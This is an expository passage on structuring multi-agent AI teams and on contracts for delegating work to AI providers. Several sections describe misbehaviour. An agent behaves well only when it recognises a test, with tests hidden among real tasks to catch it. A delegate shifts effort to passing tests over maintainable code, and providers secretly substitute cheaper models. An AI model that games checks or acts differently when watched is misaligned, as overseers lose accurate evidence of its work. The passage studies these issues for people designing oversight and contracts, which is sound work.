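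Independent teams did poorly partly because of how Kim and colleagues defined them. These teams joined their agents' answers without comparing them, which left every mistake in place. A vote or a final check might have removed some. The study also can't isolate the effect of assignment, because its teams differ at once in several of the features that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say make up a coordination structure. Those features include who may send messages to whom, who decides, how the team combines outputs and when it stops. None of the teams uses bidding.

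A single AI agent took an average of 7.2 turns, compared with 11.4 for independent teams, 26.1 for decentralised teams, 27.7 for centralised teams and 44.3 for hybrid teams. Kim and colleagues report that all structures used the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. But they also report about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for a single AI agent as for a centralised team, even though the two succeeded about equally often. These results can't both be true if they refer to the same tokens, so the number of turns is the better guide to resource use.

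### When a single AI agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. They conclude that teams stop helping once a single AI agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The figure comes from two terms in the regression. If b is the single AI agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, the effect of adding AI agents is proportional to

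0.040 − 0.236b.

This is positive for low b, negative for high b and zero at b = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%.

The threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The individual benchmarks don't follow the rule closely either. A lead agent made results worse on command-line tasks, even though a single AI agent scored well below 45% there, and discussion helped a little on office work, where a single agent scored well above 45%.

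Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but their own checks support it less strongly. When they accounted for the data coming from only six benchmarks, the term that makes extra AI agents less useful as b rises was no longer significant. The single AI agent's success rate remained a significant predictor, but that only shows that teams also do better on easier tasks. The effect has better support from software repair and command-line tasks, where 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark matched the threshold.

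The regression is more useful for choosing a structure than for predicting success. It picked the best structure in 87% of the cases that Kim and colleagues had held back, compared with 54% for a model based on capability alone. But these cases came from the same six benchmarks, and the regression predicted success rates poorly on a new kind of task. Detailed measures of coordination, such as messages per turn, added little. A model with only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of AI agents explained 36.0% of the variation in the held-back cases, and the full model explained 37.3%.

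### How many AI agents, and how strong

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine AI agents with two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralised teams gained little beyond five, and decentralised teams peaked at a smaller size. They fitted the number of turns to the curve T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of AI agents, which gives about 69 turns for six and 157 for ten. From this they infer that under a fixed budget, each AI agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. That limit doesn't hold in every case, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with a larger team.

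*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) gives a higher number of AI agents for building applications. The tokens used per AI agent fell as the team grew, reached a minimum at about eight agents, and then rose. But a firm pays for the total tokens used, so the team size with the lowest use per AI agent may not be the cheapest. For example, eight AI agents that use 10,000 tokens each cost more than four that use 15,000 each.

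A lead agent that can choose among models also has to decide which role to give the strongest. Kim and colleagues found that, on web research, a centralised team did better with strong subagents under a weak lead agent than the other way round. With Anthropic's models, a weak lead with strong subagents scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 when every member was strong. That result was an exception, since across 13 mixed teams, the centralised ones scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

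### Fixed assignments and tasks that AI agents choose

The comparison by Kim and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier and mainly measured success. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and focused on speed. It came out before the LATTE work, which has the same first author. The researchers gave teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 three programming projects: a mathematics library, a data analysis and a drawing. Each project had twenty subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on other subtasks.

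They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science for the most that extra processors can speed up a job. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and there are s processors, the job can run at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Processors can divide p among themselves, but the rest takes as long as before.

| Share that can run in parallel | Limit with five AI agents | Limit with any number |
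|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 times as fast | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. Teams gained most on highly parallel projects and hardly anything on highly serial ones, as the law predicts. Even on the parallel projects, their speedup was generally below the law's limit, although the shortfall was not significant for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its own.

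In the second experiment, the AI agents discussed the work and claimed subtasks themselves. This made the typical team slower than a single AI agent:

| Median result | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one AI agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest teammate | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

AI agents that chose their own work edited the same files at once, overwrote a teammate's work, and started subtasks before their prerequisites were ready. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. But a fast agent could take over work that a slow one had not yet started, which reduced waiting.

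The first arrangement, which Mieczkowski and colleagues call centralised, had no lead agent. People had already divided the work, and the time and tokens recorded for the teams didn't include that step. A real lead agent would use time and tokens to read the project, plan and send instructions, so the experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of centralised teams.

On highly serial projects, teams given their assignments in advance used 5.83 times as many tokens on average as a single AI agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. When AI agents chose their own tasks, token use increased with team size but speed did not.

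### Choosing the model that does the work

Several AI agents can also do the same task and combine their answers. In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) built a system called IMACS that lets researchers vary a team's members separately from the method for combining their work. They tested methods such as voting, debate and planning followed by execution, with models including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.2.

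On school mathematics problems, voting was right 60% of the time, and debate, planning and the best single model each reached 90%. On factual questions that take several steps, planning scored 0.54 and the best single model 0.53. No method clearly beat the best single model on any of the five benchmarks, though on some of them nearly all scores were perfect. The best model changed from one benchmark to another, so a lead agent would still need a way to pick the right one.

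These numbers are rough because each came from only ten questions. Chen and colleagues measured how rough by running three versions of a team that differed only in a label that voting and debate ignore. In a single run, the scores of these functionally identical teams still spread over 0.17 on average.

RACI is a management scheme that marks each person's role in a piece of work as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. Chen and colleagues used its labels in a team of AI agents and moved "accountable" from the chair, which ran on GLM-5.2, to the critic, which ran on DeepSeek. This consistently changed the results only for a method in which the accountable agent writes the final answer. On the factual questions, the average score rose from 0.34 to 0.42 in one set of three runs and from 0.34 to 0.48 in another. The label mattered here because moving it changed which model wrote the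 answer, whereas in a human firm, making people accountable is meant to give them a reason to take care.

Solo tests would have been a poor guide to which model should combine the team's answers. Working alone on the same questions, GLM-5.2 scored 0.53 and DeepSeek 0.50, yet DeepSeek was better at combining the answers. On other benchmarks and with other models, the advantage shrank, disappeared or reversed.

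Chen and colleagues therefore suggest learning the choice from experience. Their program picks a method for each task, receives a score equal to the result's quality minus a penalty for cost, and adjusts later choices. In a simulation of 400 tasks, it averaged 0.708 per task, compared with 0.669 for always using the best single method. But the researchers chose how well each method did on each type of task, following trends in published studies, so the simulation shows only that the program can learn a pattern, which may not exist in real work. In a trial with 18 real tasks, the program mostly used one cheap method.

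### How the predictions hold up

Malone and Smith's models deal with speed, messages and failures, and hold the quality of the result constant. Most experiments with teams of AI agents measure that quality, so the gains in financial analysis are not evidence for or against the models. The Princeton experiments come closer to testing the models, although their teams claimed tasks instead of bidding.

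There, decentralised choice took more messages and coped better with a slow teammate, as expected from the models. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, decentralised teams took almost as many turns as centralised ones (26.1 against 27.7). But the decentralised teams were small and used discussion to solve the problem as well as to divide it, so this is a weak test.

Malone's models don't account for the damage that AI agents did to each other's files. A decentralised market looks robust in his models because one actor's failure doesn't affect the others. At Princeton, the AI agents shared a set of files, and an agent that was working normally could spoil a teammate's work. Malone considered only the sequence of tasks within a product and the competition for actors between products.

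Sharing actors between products also saves less when the actors are AI agents. Malone and Smith (1984), in *Tradeoffs in Designing Organizations*, applied an early version of the model to computer networks as well as firms, and in both it is expensive to let a worker or a machine stand idle. A firm that pays by the token can start another copy of the same AI model when tasks pile up, and an idle copy uses no tokens. The four-hour queue from the earlier example would largely disappear even if the products shared no agents. This favours giving each product its own AI agents, which also takes the fewest messages.

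Sharing still makes sense if a provider limits how much the firm can use at once, or if one AI agent has already read the relevant files and a new copy would have to read them again. Bidding needs a similar justification, because identical copies would submit nearly identical bids and the lead agent would learn almost nothing from the 2m + 2 messages that bidding requires.

### Who does what between people and coding agents

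People have to divide work with AI agents, too. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) studied how programmers do this. They first analysed blog articles and a recorded programming session by four experienced developers who had adopted coding agents early, in 2025. Then they surveyed a wider group in 2026.

In 2025, the four developers used AI agents only in supporting roles. The developers decided what a program was for, which technology to use and how its main parts should fit together. Agents could draft specifications or suggest alternatives but not make these decisions. The developers also mostly chose for themselves what information an agent saw and how to word its instructions. Agents wrote much of the code, traced how existing programs worked and quickly built prototypes of several approaches so that a developer could choose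 one.

In Malone's terms, the developers kept the product decisions and handed over many of the production tasks. They also kept accountability. According to Ververs and colleagues, AI agents had become much more involved by 2026, but their supporting role and human accountability were fundamentally unchanged. The researchers describe their work as exploratory and don't claim that the survey represents developers in general. The four bloggers are also a select group, chosen for being highly capable and documenting their work well.

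The 2026 respondents disagreed about what collaborating with an AI agent means. Most divided development into steps for people, steps for AI agents and steps to do together, with conditions for each. Others saw collaboration as running through the whole process. Some divisions reflected personal preference rather than technical reasons. Ververs and colleagues expect these differences to cause friction in teams, since one developer may hand over a step that a colleague thinks a person should do. They also expect that developers will have to keep redefining their role as coding agents improve.

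## When the principal cannot see how hard the delegate worked

A developer who hands a step to a coding agent can read the finished code, but can't easily tell how much care or computing went into it. The billing firm has the same difficulty with C's report of forty passed tests. Economists usually suggest paying for visible results, but the principal then generally pays more than it would take to compensate the delegate for working carefully.

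### A bonus for success

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, sets out the standard model of moral hazard. The moves come in a fixed order:

1. The principal offers a contract that states the payment for each possible result.
2. The delegate accepts or refuses.
3. If it accepts, it chooses how hard to work, and the principal can't see the choice.
4. Effort and luck together produce a result that the principal can see.
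5. The principal makes the payment in the contract.

Both sides know the delegate's costs and the odds before they sign, so the delegate's ability is not hidden. The principal looks for the contract that leaves it with the most after paying the delegate, subject to two constraints. The participation constraint is that the delegate must expect to do at least as well as it could elsewhere. The incentive constraint is that the effort the principal wants must also be the best choice for the delegate.

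Suppose success is worth 100 to the principal. Careful work costs the delegate 10 and succeeds 90% of the time, while careless work costs nothing and succeeds 50% of the time. The delegate has no better offer, and the principal can't fine it. The principal pays nothing for failure and a bonus b for success, so the constraints are:

- Participation: 0.9b − 10 ≥ 0, so b must be at least 11.1.
- Incentive: 0.9b − 10 ≥ 0.5b, so b must be at least 25.

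A bonus of 15 would satisfy only the participation constraint. The delegate would accept but then expect 7.5 from careless work and only 3.5 from careful work. The smallest sufficient bonus is 25.

| Arrangement | Expected value of the result | Expected pay | Principal's gain | Delegate's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work, effort visible | 90 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Careful work, effort hidden | 90 | 22.5 | 67.5 | 12.5 |
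| Careless work | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The delegate's gain of 12.5 is its rent, the part of its pay beyond what it needed to take the job. It equals the agency loss because the principal loses exactly what the delegate gains. Hidden effort can also destroy value. If success were worth only 50, careful work would still add 20 to the expected result at a cost of 10. But the principal would keep 22.5 after paying for careful work and 25 from careless work, so it would accept careless work.

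Fines would remove the rent. The principal could pay 12.5 for success and charge 12.5 for failure. The gap between the two payments would still be 25, but expected pay would fall to 10. Holmström describes another solution for a delegate that doesn't mind risk. The principal could lease it the whole project. In this example, the delegate would pay 80 in advance and keep the 100 if the work succeeded. It would then work carefully in its own interest, but it would have to be able to lose 80.

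### Which signals belong in the contract

In 1979 Holmström and Steven Shavell independently worked out when adding another signal to a contract helps. Under their informativeness principle, a signal is valuable if and only if the principal can learn something from it about what the delegate did that the other signals don't already reveal.

Suppose the principal can also run a spot check, which careful work passes 90% of the time and careless work 50%, independently of whether the project succeeds. If the principal pays only when the project succeeds and the check passes, careful work earns the bonus 81% of the time and careless work 25%. A bonus of about 17.9 is now enough, and expected pay falls from 22.5 to 14.5. The check is worth running if it costs less than 8.

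Tossing a coin and paying the bonus only on heads would achieve nothing. Heads is equally likely after careful and careless work, so the bonus would have to double to 50, and expected pay would stay at 22.5. If the delegate disliked risk, the coin would make the contract worse.

A signal can be useful even if the delegate doesn't control it. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2016 award gives the example of a manager who influences her own firm's share price but not those of other firms. Her pay should depend on the other prices too if they help separate her work from general market conditions. A firm could also compare an AI agent's results with those of others on the same tasks, since a low score is weaker evidence of poor work if the others also scored low.

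Holmström gives the size of the loss in a burglary as an example of a signal to leave out of a contract. In his example, a householder's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much the burglar takes. The insurer should therefore make the householder pay a fixed amount after any break-in and cover the rest of the loss.

The best contract sets pay as if the principal were running a statistical test of whether the delegate worked carefully. Holmström finds this surprising because the principal chose the contract to make the delegate work carefully, and so already knows that it did. The principal still has to pay more for results that are more likely with careful work than with careless work, because otherwise the delegate would have no reason to be careful.

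### A share of the output

Real contracts are often simpler, with a fixed payment plus a share b of the output. Suppose the principal offers such a contract and the delegate chooses effort e at a cost of ½ce², where c determines how quickly the cost rises with effort. The output is worth e + ε, where ε is luck with mean zero and variance σ². The delegate dislikes risk, and r measures how strongly.

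The delegate adds effort until its share of the extra output no longer covers the extra cost, which happens at e = b/c. Under the standard assumptions (normally distributed luck and a constant dislike of risk), bearing the risk costs the delegate ½rb²σ². The two sides together gain

b/c − b²/(2c) − ½rb²σ².

The fixed payment only moves money between them, so it drops out. The total is largest when

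b = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

If rcσ² is 1, the delegate should get half the output. If the variance of luck triples, its share should fall to a quarter. The share also falls if the delegate dislikes risk more or if extra effort gets harder more quickly. A delegate that doesn't mind risk (r = 0) gets the whole output, as it does when it rents the project.

In 1987 Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a linear contract can be the best possible contract when the delegate keeps adjusting its effort as results come in. Without such conditions, linearity is only a convenient assumption. In the formula, agency loss comes from the delegate's dislike of risk, while in the bonus example it came from the ban on fines. The contracts that researchers have designed for AI services mostly resemble the bonus example, because they rule out payments from the provider to the user and assume that the provider cares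 only about its expected profit.

### Passing tests and maintainable code

All these contracts depend on the principal being able to measure the work it cares about. But a firm that orders software wants code that passes its tests and that programmers can still change in two years, and it can check only the first of these straight away.

Suppose a delegate will put in ten hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how it divides them. At the firm's request, it spends five on passing the tests and five on keeping the code maintainable. If the program's value is the product of the hours spent on each, it is 25. Now the firm adds a small bonus for every test that passes. The delegate moves all ten hours to the tests, and the value falls to zero. In a less extreme case, it would move only some of its hours to the tests.

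Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, used this idea to explain why employers pay fixed wages even where they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. A bonus for the measurable task draws effort away from the other task, and a more effective bonus draws away more, so the employer may do better paying no bonus.

This advice works only if the delegate will do reasonable work for a fixed fee. The delegate in the bonus example would not, so its principal has to pay for results and accept some distortion. The principal can reduce the distortion by finding a way to measure the neglected task. The billing firm could, for example, hold back part of the fee until another AI agent has tried to add a new type of invoice to the code. It could also give the two tasks to different delegates.

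Holmström cites the Wells Fargo scandal, in which managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses, as an example of powerful but misaligned incentives. He had made a related mistake as a young planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, where he proposed that factories pay a market-like price for investment funds. He now thinks firms should usually avoid strong financial incentives internally. He says performance pay suits stable industries and jobs where success is easy to quantify (Baskin, *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives*).

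### Paying by the token or by the month

An AI provider chooses how much effort to put into each request, because it decides which model runs and how much that model computes. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, applied the moral-hazard model to this choice and started the line of research on contracts described below. In their example, a healthcare provider pays for the most advanced model to summarise medical notes, but the AI provider could send some of the notes to a cheaper model. Because output varies from one run to the next, the customer might attribute a poor summary to chance.

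Suppose a strong model costs the provider $6 per million tokens to run and a weak one $2. The user pays either $10 per million tokens or a flat $10 for the job.

| What the provider does | Profit if paid per token | Profit from the flat fee |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, 1 million tokens | $4 | $4 |
| Strong model, 1.5 million tokens | $6 | $1 |
| Strong model, half a million tokens | $2 | $7 |
| Weak model, 1 million tokens | $8 | $8 |

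A provider paid per token gains from long answers, while one paid a flat subscription gains from short ones, even when the task needs more work. Both gain from using a weaker model.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give the recent example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which users complained had become worse at complex engineering. Boris Cherny, who created the tool, attributed this to letting the model decide how long to think and setting the default effort level to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret these changes as increasing profit at users' expense, but the changes were also supposed to make the tool faster, which users want. The case shows that a provider can reduce effort for everyone by changing a setting, but it doesn't establish Anthropic's reason for doing so.

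A provider paid per token could also overstate the number of tokens. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the provider could report four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The user would pay twice as much for the same word and could not prove the overcharge.

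One safeguard would be to make providers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, so that an implausible split would stand out. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that a provider would then have no efficient way, in general, to find the longest split that still looks plausible. But a provider can profit without finding the longest one. The researchers wrote a program that finds longer plausible splits, and in tests with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the extra revenue was often higher than the cost of running it.

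They conclude that the price of a token has to be proportional to its number of characters. If every character costs the same, splitting a word differently can't change the bill. The profit margin then varies from token to token, but the provider can set the price per character to keep its average margin the same. This removes only the incentive to miscount tokens, since the provider still earns more by giving a wordy answer or using a cheaper model.

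### Is the advertised model the one that answered?

If users could check which model had answered, they would not need a special contract to prevent substitution. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit study by Cai and colleagues, who tried many methods and found it hard to detect substitution from a model's responses alone. Cai and colleagues suggest more radical remedies, such as requiring providers to release statistical data or using hardware that can verify which model ran. Sun and colleagues have developed audits for a different kind of overcharging, in which a provider adds tokens to reasoning the user never sees.

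A provider can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model only occasionally. Suppose the advertised model completes 61% of tasks and the cheaper one 50%. If the provider sends 5% of tasks to the cheaper model, the overall success rate falls by only 0.55 percentage points. A user who relied on success rates would need about 31,000 results before this difference reached twice the standard error. An audit that compared the wording of answers might need fewer, but the user would still have to know what the advertised model's answers look like.

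### Contracts as statistical tests

Under the 2024 contracts, the user does not need to identify the model. The user commits in advance to a payment for each quality score, and an automatic evaluator scores the answers. The evaluator can be a set of tests for code or another language model for other text. The payments must make the best model the most profitable one for the provider to use.

Users rarely know what it costs a provider to run its models. Saig and colleagues' method therefore requires only an upper limit, D, on how much more the best model costs to run than the cheapest. They proved that the best contract under this uncertainty pays the result of a statistical test multiplied by an amount of money. The test checks whether a score is more typical of the best model or of a cheaper one.

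Let FP be the probability that a cheaper model passes the test, and let TP and FN be the probabilities that the best model passes and fails it. To minimize the largest possible payment, a user should choose the test with the smallest FP + FN, which makes that payment D/(1 − FP − FN). To minimize expected pay, the user should choose the test with the smallest FP/TP, which makes expected pay D/(1 − FP/TP). In the earlier example, where D = 10, FP = 0.5, TP = 0.9 and FN = 0.1, these formulas give a bonus of 25 and expected pay of 22.5.

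Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models, assuming the user wanted the largest. On two sets of programming problems, not knowing the provider's exact costs raised the necessary payment by just under 15%. The contract for the easier problems cost more because the models' success rates were closer together, which made a passed test weaker evidence of which model had written the code.

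They also used 80 conversational prompts and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10. The contract with the lowest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst score, a base amount for scores in between and extra for the best. The contract with the lowest expected payment paid only for the best scores, which could put off a provider that dislikes risk. They calculated these results from benchmark data and rough estimates of electricity costs, without testing the contracts on real providers.

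### Inspecting only some answers

More accurate scores allow smaller bonuses, but good evaluation can cost more than it saves. The adaptive contracts of 2026 therefore start with a cheap check, whose result determines whether the user pays for a more thorough one.

Saig and colleagues tested the idea on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o, and the user wanted GPT-4o. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. In the thorough check, a person compared the answer with GPT-4 Turbo's. Under the best contract, the user inspected only short answers, paying $0.47 for each one that beat GPT-4 Turbo's, and paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it.

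The user's expected gain was $1.00 per answer, 14% more than with the best contract that did not adapt, which paid according to length alone. The result depends on the researchers' assumption that an answer better than the reference is worth $2 to the user. The models are also old, and length was informative partly because GPT-4o mini had a peculiar tendency to write longer answers than the more expensive GPT-4o.

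A second experiment used newer OpenAI models, up to GPT-5, and 500 software faults from the benchmark SWE-bench. The user first ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When the extra tests cost little, it was best to run them after both initial tests passed. At a higher price, it was better to run them only after both had failed, and when the price rose further, not to run them at all. The researchers modelled the tests as independent, but the simple policies were still best when the model allowed some correlation between tests.

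Random inspection is even cheaper in theory, but no best contract exists, because the principal can always save money by inspecting less often and paying more. Suppose inspection would reveal whether the delegate in the bonus example had worked carefully. The principal could inspect 1% of jobs and pay 1,000 for each one done carefully. Expected pay would be 10 per job, which just covers the delegate's cost, and the principal would save 99% of the cost of inspecting every job. Inspecting 0.1% of jobs and paying 10,000 would be cheaper still. A delegate with any dislike of risk would also refuse these terms. Saig and colleagues therefore also studied contracts in which inspection can only reduce the payment, as when a closer look at some code reveals a security hole.

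### Choosing the model and the number of tokens

A provider that runs the right model can still stop it too early. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, August 2026) describes a contract for a delegate that chooses both the model and the number of tokens. The user sees only the quality of the result and gives the delegate a share α of the result's value.

Quality follows the same type of curve as in ZEBRA, here written M(1 − e^(−kx)), where x is the number of tokens and M is the model's highest possible accuracy. If a token costs the delegate c, it adds tokens until the next one would cost more than the delegate's share of the improvement, which gives

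x = (1/k) ln(αMk/c).

If the delegate's share α is below c/(Mk), the delegate buys no tokens. If only one model were available, the user's best offer would be the square root of that threshold. A larger share would make the delegate work harder but leave the user with too little of the result.

When the delegate can choose between two models, it usually switches to the better one once its share reaches a certain level. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to two small Llama models on mathematics problems. The smaller model reached at most 50% accuracy, and the larger reached at most 82% at four times the cost per token. If only the larger model were available, their formula would set the delegate's share at about 23%. But with both available, the delegate prefers the smaller model until its share reaches 37%. The higher share is still worth paying, because the user then keeps the equivalent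 of about 45 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 37 points under the best contract for the smaller model.

Reasoning models can make switching more expensive, because they use many tokens before they get any answers right. For a pair of DeepSeek models, the delegate did not switch to the better model until the share reached 73%. In other pairs, it preferred the same model at every possible share, either the cheaper one or the better one.

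Sreenivas and Larson then had simple learning programs play the delegate, choosing models and token budgets by trial and error. On the mathematics problems, the learned switching points were typically within 10% to 15% of the calculated ones. In the Llama case, a program playing the user also learned to offer close to the best share. The programs were set to maximise the payoffs in the researchers' model, so the tests show that a delegate can learn to respond as calculated, but not that AI companies do. The researchers also chose most of the token costs so that switching would occur, and they assume that checking quality is free and that both sides know the costs and the value of the task.

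### Users who can leave at any time

Users usually buy AI services with no fixed end date and can cancel at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, October 2026) shows that this can undermine contracts that work well for a fixed period.

If the user pays for each success and leaves after the first one, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lowest average cost per success. Velasevic and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50 software faults, where Opus succeeded 61% of the time and Sonnet 50%. Opus cost about 3.4 times as much per attempt and therefore about 2.8 times as much per success, so the provider would choose Sonnet. For a user who needs only one success and can recognise it, the harm is mainly a longer wait, but it is more serious if each failed attempt causes damage.

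For a fixed number of tasks, the contract with the lowest expected pay gives the provider a large sum only if every task succeeds. But if the user leaves after the first failure, the record always contains a failure and the provider never gets paid, so it may as well use the cheaper model. A fixed monthly payment has the same effect because it doesn't depend on quality.

The anytime contract pays the provider a fixed sum when the user leaves if the full record of results is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one. Suppose the promised model succeeds 90% of the time and the cheaper one 50%. The ratio of the record's likelihood under the cheaper model to its likelihood under the promised one starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each failure by 0.5/0.1, or 5. The provider gets paid if the ratio is 1 or lower when the user leaves.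 It therefore needs at least three successes to offset one failure and at least six to offset two.

The sum must be large enough to make the promised model worthwhile whatever rule the user follows for leaving. For each rule, Velasevic and colleagues divide the extra cost of the promised model by a measure of how much the two models' records would differ. The highest result is the necessary payment. They proved that any contract that works for every rule must have a maximum payment at least this high.

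An honest provider can miss the payment through bad luck. If the user pays as long as the ratio is at most 20, the chance of this is at most 5%, no matter when the user leaves. But this more lenient test also makes the cheaper model more likely to pass, so the payment has to be larger.

Velasevic and colleagues also designed an audit for users who don't know how often each model succeeds. The provider promises an average score, and the user keeps a running number that starts at 1. After each result, the user multiplies it by 1 + λ(promised score − actual score), where λ is a stake chosen in advance. Results below the promised score raise the number, and results above it lower the number. If success counts as 1, failure as 0 and the promise is 0.9, a stake of about 4.4 gives the factors of 0.56 and 5 above. Other stakes make the test less efficient, but only slightly if they are close to the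 right one. The audit needs only the promised score, but calculating a sufficient payment requires estimates of the models' costs and success rates.

Using the same benchmark, they designed a contract to get a provider to use Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They calculated that it also made Sonnet 4.5 more profitable for the provider than every other Claude model on the leaderboard. But in general, a contract that deters a provider from using one cheap model may not deter it from using another that is less accurate and more expensive than the first.

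### Who can set such terms

The contracts rest on assumptions that may fail in practice:

- Somebody knows how each model's scores are distributed. A user can estimate this from past results, but benchmark prompts are less varied than real work, and providers keep changing their models.
- The provider maximises profit. Whether the models themselves react to pay is a separate question. The contracts also leave out a provider's fear of losing its reputation, which may discourage substitution without any special payment.
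- The score measures what the user values. If it doesn't, the contract has the same fault as a bonus for passing tests, because the provider gains by improving the score alone.
- The user can set the terms. In the standard model the principal writes the contract, but Artola Velasco and colleagues observe that AI providers set their prices unilaterally and leave users with little leverage.

Saig and colleagues suggest that large buyers, such as a major healthcare company, could negotiate their own payment schemes, and that providers might offer such schemes to attract customers. Velasevic and colleagues add that users could coordinate to gain bargaining power.

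Payment per token and subscriptions were still the two main pricing models in July 2026, according to Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen. They report that several prominent providers were promoting outcome-based pricing, but don't say how many customers used it. Their example is Amazon's 2026 guidance for businesses that use AI agents, which suggests paying a recruitment service one amount for each candidate it screens successfully and another for each hire.

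Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think payment for computing may persist if providers compete mainly on performance. If a few providers dominate, only powerful customers will be able to negotiate payment by outcome. Payment by outcome could also spread because customers like it. Even then, customers would have to choose the outcomes carefully. A recruitment service paid for each hire has little reason to care whether the new employee stays a year, unless part of its payment depends on that too.

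## Choosing a delegate and deciding how much to leave to it

Paying for good results helps only if the delegate can deliver them. The bonus example assumed that both sides knew before signing how likely careful work was to succeed. A firm that hires an AI agent from an outside provider usually knows less than the provider about the agent's ability, a problem called adverse selection. After choosing a delegate, the firm still has to decide which choices to leave to it.

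### Paying for the average

Suppose finished invoicing code is worth 100 to the firm. Half the candidates for the job are strong. They succeed 90% of the time and cost their providers 75 per job. The other half are weak, succeed 50% of the time and cost 30. If the firm could tell them apart, it could pay between 75 and 90 for a strong candidate or between 30 and 50 for a weak one, and both sides would gain.

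If the firm can't tell strong candidates from weak ones, it won't pay more than their average value of 70. Strong candidates cost 75 to provide, so providers withdraw them. Only weak ones remain, and the firm lowers its offer to 50 or less. The usual textbook example is the used car market, where buyers who can't recognise a faulty car offer an average price, and the owners of sound cars prefer to keep them.

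Strong candidates don't always leave. If they would accept as little as 65, they would stay at a price of 70, and the firm would pay less than they are worth and more than the weak ones are worth.

### Trials, menus and track records

The firm could set each candidate three trial tasks. A strong candidate passes all three 73% of the time and a weak one 13% of the time, so a candidate that passes them all has an 85% chance of being strong. Such a candidate is worth 84 on average, so the firm can afford to pay a strong candidate's price. But the firm turns away about a quarter of the strong candidates. Three trials as large as the real job would cost more than the job is worth, so trials make sense only if the tasks are small or the firm has a lot of work to give out.

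Trials can also fail if an AI agent behaves well only when it recognises a test. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a 2024 proposal by Chen and others (not the team behind IMACS) to mix tests with real tasks without revealing which is which. If the agent's memory is imperfect and the principal can run enough tests, an agent with bad intentions either is eventually caught or keeps behaving well to avoid being detected. In theory, the principal then does as well as if it had known the agent's intentions, but only if the agent can't recognise the tests.

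The firm can also offer a menu of contracts and learn whether a candidate is strong or weak from the one it chooses. For example, the firm might offer either 84 for a successful job and nothing for a failed one, or a flat fee of 43. A strong candidate expects 75.6 from the first contract, just above its cost, and would lose money on the flat fee. A weak candidate expects only 42 from the first contract, so it takes the flat fee.

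The firm pays the weak candidate 13 more than its cost, because a weak candidate offered a much lower flat fee would imitate a strong one. Fines for failure would make the extra 13 unnecessary. If the firm paid 90 for success and charged 60 for failure, a strong candidate would still expect to earn 75, but a weak one would expect 15 and would prefer a flat fee of 30.

A track record can distinguish strong candidates from weak ones if providers expect more work. A provider that passed off a weak AI agent as a strong one would save 45 per job. If it earns 10 on each honest job and would lose the next 100 jobs once the firm found out, getting caught would cost it 1,000. The deception then pays only if it goes unnoticed for more than 22 jobs.

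An AI agent's record can be misleading because the provider may have changed the model since. Other people's corrections can also hide the agent's mistakes, which *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls masking. If an agent's work is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer fixes 70% of the errors, the delivered work is right 90% of the time. A firm that looked only at delivered work would overestimate the agent's accuracy by 35%, and might dismiss the reviewer. Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction, and using the uncorrected results to decide how much authority the agent gets. The theory behind this advice has mostly been tested in simulations on synthetic data, but this recommendation follows from the arithmetic alone.

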